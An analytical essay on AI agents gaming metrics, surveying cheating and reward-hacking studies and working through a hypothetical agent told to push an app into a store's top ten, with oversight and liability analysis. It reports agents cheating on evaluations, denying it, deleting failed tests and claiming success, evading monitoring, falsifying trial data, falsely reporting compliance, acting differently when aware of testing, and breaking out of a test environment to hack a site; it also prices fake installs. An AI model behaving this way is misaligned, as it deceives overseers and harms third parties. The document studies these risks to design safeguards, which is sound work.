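The researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed in advance that they might meet an AI at some point. A defender could argue that only a secret test can measure how persuasive bots are in ordinary conversation, because people behave differently if they know a bot is present. The volunteers' results would have been somewhat less natural, but nobody would have confided in an invented trauma survivor without first agreeing to the risk.

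### How often current models cheat

Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well on its measured objective in a way its designers did not want. The agent finds the method itself, often in the middle of a task.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in which an agent had to find a hidden string of characters. It counted a run as cheating if the agent broke the test's rules or went outside the task's scope, for example by searching for a published answer or attacking the system that ran the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

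*最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026) reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs per model, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of neighboring models is unreliable. In one run, a faulty setup made the task impossible, but the agent kept trying and ran code that contacted outside internet services. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

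Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a newer set of tests, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

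Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). They cheated more often on a Goodhart Labs benchmark that tempts agents with obvious shortcuts, where *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) puts their rates at about 10% and 30%. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on how often a task offers a shortcut and how attractive that shortcut is.

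Problems are rarer in everyday work, where many tasks offer no loophole. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe misrepresentation of success, and about 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion was complete.

A low rate can still include serious incidents. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and, without any person choosing the target, hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

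### How much instructions help

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and had every run audited. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. Another prompt included instructions to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the answer. The strictest included a list of forbidden behaviors and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure.

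The table compares the effect of the strictest prompt with results for two Claude models on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The Claude figures come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview.

| Task | Model | Cheating with no instruction | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Average of 22 models | 33.0% | 8.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
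| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Instructions not to cheat usually reduce cheating a great deal, but they do not eliminate it. Under the strictest prompt, eight of the 22 models still passed some cybersecurity tasks by cheating. They also searched the web less and tried more often to find the answer in the testing system.

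Kouremetis found that the instructions increased cheating in four models. Each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so one extra case of cheating raises its rate by more than four percentage points. Some of these increases may be due to chance, and so may the rise for Opus 4.6 on computer-use tasks.

Instructions can also push a model toward dishonesty. A seller, for example, could prompt a model to assert claims it knows are false. According to a September 2026 system card from Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 went along with such prompts more often than other recent Claude models did.

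Some models change their behavior when told they are being tested, as well as when told the rules. peralice added a sentence to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measured behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was one unusual task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But if Fable often recognizes a test without being told, its measured rates will understate how much it cheats in real use.

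cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to related evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, its internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say whether this made the model behave better or worse.

### From test scores to public counts

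Nearly all of these measurements involve coding or cybersecurity tasks, so applying them to an agent told to raise a song's streams is an inference. One reason to take it seriously is that society's rules resemble the scoring systems used in training (Mou, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Both set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and leave some of their purpose unstated. Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum has the same form.

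The inference is weaker if cheating is mostly habit. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes reflexes that a model picked up in training from the flexible pursuit of reward. It suggests that the known problems look like reflexes, because they persist even when the prompt removes any reason for them. A habit of tampering with software tests might never lead an agent to buy streams from a bot seller, whereas flexible pursuit of a high score would be more likely to. Fable 5.1's nearly constant cheating rate fits the reflex explanation better than Fable 5.2's sharp drop does.

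### Agents that did not cheat

Some models have not cheated when tested. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks where an agent could skip a check or tamper with the evaluation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. One of Kouremetis's 22 models did not cheat even without being told not to.

An agent that leaves a loophole alone may still not report it, and there is much less evidence on whether agents report loopholes than on whether they exploit them. The Moltbook agent that reported a flaw in the voting system also published working code for exploiting it. Agents can look for flaws when that is their task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to search benchmarks for ways to score without doing the work. Evaluators mostly count cheating, so it is hard to say how often an agent reports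 a flaw without being asked when its task is to get a high score.

### Agents and human operators

No published experiment has given people and agents the same platform and the same number to raise, so the comparison below combines separate pieces of evidence.

| | Human operators | AI agents | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | Average of $2.16 for an app review | About 2 cents to write one | Human price measured; agent cost inferred |
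| Speed of adaptation | Smith tried AI songs seven months after his first warning | New instructions changed the method of cheating immediately | Both observed; agents' advantage inferred |
| Variety of output | Limited by workers' time | Can fit each item to its reader | Inferred |
| Awareness of rules | Smith denied fraud while committing it | Responses to rules and tests differ by model | Measured for agents; individual cases for people |

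The two-cent figure assumes that a model reads 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and writes 300. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so the reading costs 0.8 cents and the writing 1.2 cents. Preparing a code contribution would cost $10 if the agent read a million tokens and wrote 50,000, whether or not the maintainer accepted it. An agent also needs an account to post from, and it pays as much as a person does for a verified purchase on Amazon.

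Kouremetis compared separate runs under different prompts, so the change in method does not show that an agent adapted to being caught. An agent that gets no signal when a platform discounts its plays may keep repeating a failed method, as a person might.

Agents' output may also be less varied than it looks. A thousand agents running on one model are more likely than a thousand paid reviewers to share habits that a platform can learn to recognize, as Schäfer and colleagues' detector did with generated reviews.

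Knowing a rule does not always stop an agent from breaking it. In some sessions Zhang studied, an agent reasoned that it should not disable tests and then did so anyway. A person who knowingly breaks a rule risks a fine or prison, as Smith did. An agent faces no such penalty, so any deterrent has to work through its training, instructions or the people who run it.

Training against misuse can also be weakened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well a version of the model with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. That version did better than the equivalent version of Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. A model that refuses to create a fake audience may therefore still be able to create one.

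## Giving an agent a public metric as its goal

Suppose a small company with a recipe app on Google Play gives an AI agent $30,000, an advertising account and the right to post on the company's social media pages, and tells it to get the app into the store's top ten. The app gets 1,000 installs a day. 9to5Mac (2022) put the threshold for the US top ten at about 29,000 a day for apps other than games, so the agent needs about 28,000 more on a single day.

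### The routes to the top ten

The table uses the 2019 prices from Farooqi and colleagues, with the price of paid installs doubled to cover intermediaries. It also assumes that $30,000 of development work would bring in 500 more installs a day.

| Route | Installs that day per $1,000 | Cost of 28,000 in one day | The company's likely view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the app | 17 | Out of reach | Welcome |
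| Ordinary advertising | 820 | $34,160 | Acceptable |
| Paid installs that require some activity | 962 | $29,120 | Unacceptable |
| Paid installs that require only opening the app | 8,333 | $3,360 | Unacceptable |

Per dollar, the cheapest installs raise the count ten times as much as advertising and about 500 times as much as improving the app. The prices are old, and Google's charts also count engagement, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

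The company would rank the routes very differently. An improved app would gain 182,500 extra installs over a year, at 16 cents each, but a chart based on recent volume leaves out nearly all of them. When Farooqi and colleagues bought installs for their test app, only about 0.4% of the installs led to someone using its main feature the next day. At that rate, 28,000 of the cheapest installs would give the company 117 users at $29 each. If a fifth of the people who came through advertising returned the next day, each returning user would cost $6.10.

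A high rank would also attract genuine users, but it may not last. Pierce reports in *The biggest app in the whole wide world* that 568 apps have reached first place among free apps in Apple's US store since 2012, and that 478 of them spent ten days or fewer there. One of these, Focus Friend, was first for a single day in August 2025. According to Appfigures' *The App That Dethroned ChatGPT Isn't What You'd Expect* (2025), it was 48th two weeks later and soon left the overall chart, though it had reached 1.9 million devices. Several developers told Pierce that being number one made it easier to get meetings with potential partners. A company could therefore reasonably want the rank itself, but probably not enough to risk being removed from the store.

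Spending the full $30,000 on advertising would leave the app 3,410 installs short of 28,000. The most tempting plan is to spend $454 on the cheapest paid installs and the rest on advertising, which would reach 28,000. This plan is mostly honest, since over 98% of the money would go to ordinary ads. The invoice for the remainder might list only "user acquisition".

Google's *User Ratings, Reviews, and Installs* prohibits attempts to manipulate an app's placement, including by inflating install counts through illegitimate means. If a company told its agent to reach the top ten, that instruction would make a violation easier to prove, because the agent presumably bought rewarded installs to change the ranking. An agent told to find users might have bought them as ordinary marketing.

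### Stating the target and the forbidden means

A better instruction would be to increase the number of people who still use the app after four weeks, without posing as a customer or paying for installs, ratings or reviews. The agent would also have to stop and report if honest methods were not enough.

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models workplace tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, and pressed the agents to keep going until they finished. The agents broke the rule in 8.5% of runs when the user had stated it, but in 43.6% when the same rule appeared only in an internal document. In nearly all the document cases, the agent had already opened the relevant passage. The company should therefore put the important store rules in the instruction itself, rather than telling the agent to consult the store's policies.

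Without the pressure to finish, the rates were 4.7% and 32.2%, so adding "don't stop until it's done" to a prompt is risky. Softening the prompt's demand for a result may help less. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models performance targets that conflicted with stated constraints. Across its paired runs, the models broke the constraints 34% of the time when told to ensure the result and 29% when the prompt only described the result's benefits.

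A list of forbidden tactics is easy to write but hard to keep complete. RevenueCat reports that Apple has begun rejecting apps that ask for a rating while new users are still setting them up. The rule Apple cites is not new, but the tactic was common, so an agent with an older list would have considered it safe. A list can also be too broad. A ban on all incentives would rule out the free food that Taco Bell and other chains have openly offered in exchange for downloads.

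### Checking results the agent cannot influence

The company could count four-week users from server logs that the agent cannot edit. One of Li and colleagues' scenarios shows why the agent should not have write access. A model recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite 50 eligible patients but found only 30. It called the other 25 patients' test results data-entry errors and changed them to make those patients eligible.

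Even with the logs protected, the agent could pay people to keep opening the app. Someone else at the company could ask a random sample of users whether they found the app useful. With 400 replies, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The survey would add a month's delay, and satisfied users might be more likely to reply. It should remain only a check, because an agent rewarded for the survey score would have a reason to game that too.

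A person should also inspect some of the results directly, since the agent's report may be false. Lee and colleagues used another model to classify 178 final reports by agents that had broken a rule under pressure to finish. The agents falsely claimed compliance in 60 of the reports and disclosed the violation in only 67.

The inspector's chance of catching the agent depends heavily on what they sample. In the mostly honest plan, the $454 might be one payment out of 1,000, so a random check of 50 payments would have a 5% chance of including it. But the installs it bought would be 13.5% of the 28,000 new ones, so a random sample of 30 installs would almost certainly include some. The inspector might still not recognize them, because many honest users also open an app once and never return. Checking every payment to a new supplier would also be sensible, and would take little time if the agent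 uses only a few.

### Limits, alarms and a stopping rule

A spending cap limits the damage from anything the inspector misses. At $1,000 a day, the agent could buy at most 8,333 of the cheapest installs, too few to reach the top ten. But the cap would prevent an honest launch campaign, and it would not block the $454 purchase. So the company also needs a list of approved suppliers and, because posts cost almost nothing, a separate limit on posts.

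The payment system should enforce these limits, with no emergency override that the agent can use. In Lee and colleagues' judged sample, the most common way to break a rule was to take an exception route after the normal one was blocked.

If installs jump from 1,000 to 29,000, the company should suspend the agent's purchases until someone finds out why, though sometimes nobody can. *Another Overnight Sensation Comes and Goes* (Appfigures, 2022) describes an app that went from about 1,000 downloads a day to 241,000, then fell to 18,000 within days, for reasons the analyst could not work out. Suspending only the purchases would let a real hit continue, though the company might miss the best day to advertise. An agent could also avoid the alarm by raising the count gradually, much as Michael Smith avoided detection by spreading streams over many songs.

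The last safeguard is to stop when installs keep rising but lasting use does not. The company should choose the threshold in advance, such as 50 users who stay four weeks for every $1,000 spent. Advertising would pass if about 6% of the people it brought in stayed that long. The cheapest paid installs would fail, since $1,000 of them would leave only about 35 users even the next day.

A one-day push for the top ten would end long before the four-week figures arrived. The company could release $3,000 at a time and wait for the results of each round, but ten rounds would take most of a year, and no single round would buy enough advertising to reach the top ten. The company could also stop a good campaign because of bad luck, since a round that should produce 150 lasting users could easily produce 130. A company that insists on the chart position has to give up much of the protection of releasing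 money in stages, which is a good reason not to make the position the goal.

### Who is responsible for what the agent does

Suppose the agent buys the paid installs and posts several reviews while posing as a satisfied customer, although nobody told it to do either. The installs break the store's rules, and the reviews break consumer law in countries such as the United Kingdom.

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if someone else supplied the agent. It expects someone with appropriate experience to review AI-generated marketing regularly and the business to correct problems quickly.

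A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses this case alongside a California case in which a court let a claim proceed on the theory that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent. Suppliers of AI systems may therefore face claims too.

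App stores have likewise long held developers responsible for the services they hire. MacRumors' *Apple Warns Developers Not to Manipulate App Store Rankings* (2012) quotes a warning that covers developers who use a service to manipulate charts, even if they take no part themselves. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, a developer can lose their account for such conduct, but may regain it by submitting an improvement plan that Apple approves and carrying it out.

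The company might reply that it could not have foreseen the agent's actions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether foreseeability is a suitable test when agents are so unpredictable. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that, because of published incidents, deployers already know or ought to know that agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions. That argument is convincing in this example because buying installs is a well-known way to climb a chart and by far the cheapest. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the security researcher Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the system had not gone rogue but "was asked to do something, and it did it."

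*Delegation Rights* (2026) sensibly suggests holding responsible whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The company chose the goal, supplied the money and could see the invoices, so it bears most of the responsibility. The agent's developer bears more if the model ignored a clear prohibition or falsely reported that it had complied. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that no established legal doctrine covers such failures, though courts might use product liability or make developers give up unjust profits. Calling the agent an independent actor would be a mistake because companies would use that independence to limit their own liability, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns.

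A company that banned paid installs, discovered on its own that its agent had bought some, and told Google would deserve milder treatment than one that never checked. To show that it had done these things, the company would need to keep its instructions to the agent, the agent's logs and the payment records.

### From one app to many institutions

One misranked recipe app does little harm. The argument that such cases could lead to large-scale risk has four premises. If all four hold, many organizations could rely on the same false number and make the same mistake before anyone corrects it.

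*Many agents optimize the same public numbers.* AppTweak, an app-marketing company, already advertises "always-on agents" for improving apps' visibility and managing ads in Apple's store. Each app that enters a top ten pushes another out, so a developer whose cautious agent keeps losing has a reason to relax the agent's rules, even if no agents coordinate. It is unclear how many developers use such agents or how many of the agents would cheat.

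Institutions and other agents rely on those numbers. AppTweak examined more than 125,000 app recommendations by ChatGPT and found that app-store listings made up 47.5% of the sources cited (Roy, 2026, *Which sources AI search engines cite when recommending apps*). Listings contain descriptions as well as ratings, so this doesn't show how much the ratings mattered.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They had three models shop on a mock website and randomly varied products' ratings, review counts and positions. All three models favored higher ratings and more reviews. The researchers' estimates imply that placing a product in the top row multiplied the odds that a model chose it by 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference. These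 models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be less easily swayed.

*Errors grow unnoticed.* Suppose a program takes first place with 20,000 fake downloads, and 1,000 agents a day then install whatever ranks first. After *t* days, fakes make up

20,000/(20,000 + 1,000*t*)

of the downloads it has gained. That is half after 20 days and a tenth after 180. If its rivals gain nothing in the meantime, the program keeps first place even after the platform removes every fake. Complaints from users could break the cycle, so this premise is strongest for faults that users don't notice, such as software that quietly copies their files. It may also be hard to find out who caused the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when thousands of agents influence one another, no single person's choices may explain what one of them did.

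*Correction comes late.* In July 2025, Hussein Saleh reported to Apple that fake versions of Meta's advertising app were taking over users' Facebook sessions. Apple took down the individual apps but treated the wider report as outside its scope. *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Saleh's finding that sixteen months later there were 19 new fake apps, and that Apple was selling such apps the top ad position in its search results. AI companies can be slow too. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. But slow corrections attract more attention than quick ones, and ClawHub fixed its download counter within a day of learning about the flaw.

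Together, the premises make widespread, expensive mistakes plausible. A catastrophe would also require the false number to control something vital and hard to reverse. An app chart does not, but a download count might if many companies' agents used it to choose software for important systems.

### Three objections

People have always gamed metrics, and institutions have coped. In 2012, according to MacRumors, a company allegedly offered to use bots to put an app in Apple's top 25 for $5,000. The chart still remained a fair guide to popularity. Pierce's list of apps that spent at least 100 days in first place includes YouTube, TikTok and ChatGPT, all genuinely popular. On GitHub, suspected fake stars never exceeded about 1% of the monthly total. Shoppers and investors also learn to distrust a number after being misled by it.

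This record is a good reason to doubt that gamed metrics alone would bring down an institution. But institutions often took years to respond, as with Smith, and in the meantime the cost of human labor limited how much manipulation they faced. Agents weaken that limit. Institutions have also sometimes coped by abandoning the metric, as Digg did with its votes. People can easily do without a news ranking, but a company whose agents choose software by download count would need another way to choose.

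A more hopeful objection is that capable agents will understand what people really want. An agent that knows the recipe company wants satisfied users would not need a list of forbidden methods. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no constraints in 80 of Li and colleagues' runs, so an agent can behave well under pressure.

But an agent can understand a rule and still break it. When Li and colleagues later asked the other 11 models to judge their own violations, the models called 83% of them unethical. Violations may be easier to recognize afterward than during a task, but Lee and colleagues found that agents usually wrote down the rule before breaking it. Newer models were not reliably better. Between generations, the violation rate fell in five model families and rose in four, though several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

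Even if most agents become trustworthy, a developer who wants to cheat can choose one that isn't, or give a faithful agent dishonest instructions. A small minority of manipulators can take most of the top places.

Defenders gain the same tools as attackers. A store can also see account links and payment details that an attacker cannot, and it can change its ranking formula whenever it likes. Shadow AI Watch (2026) quotes the British regulator as saying that it can use AI and agentic systems to detect breaches of the law "at an unprecedented pace and scale".

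This may be the best of the three objections when a platform wants to stop manipulation and can do so before paying out. Better tools help less when the delay has another cause. Apple already had Saleh's report and samples of the fake apps, so a better detector alone would not have solved the problem. Defenders must also avoid punishing honest developers, while an attacker can keep trying after many failures. An outside agent choosing an app sees only the public listing, so even a very capable one depends on the store to use the private data well.
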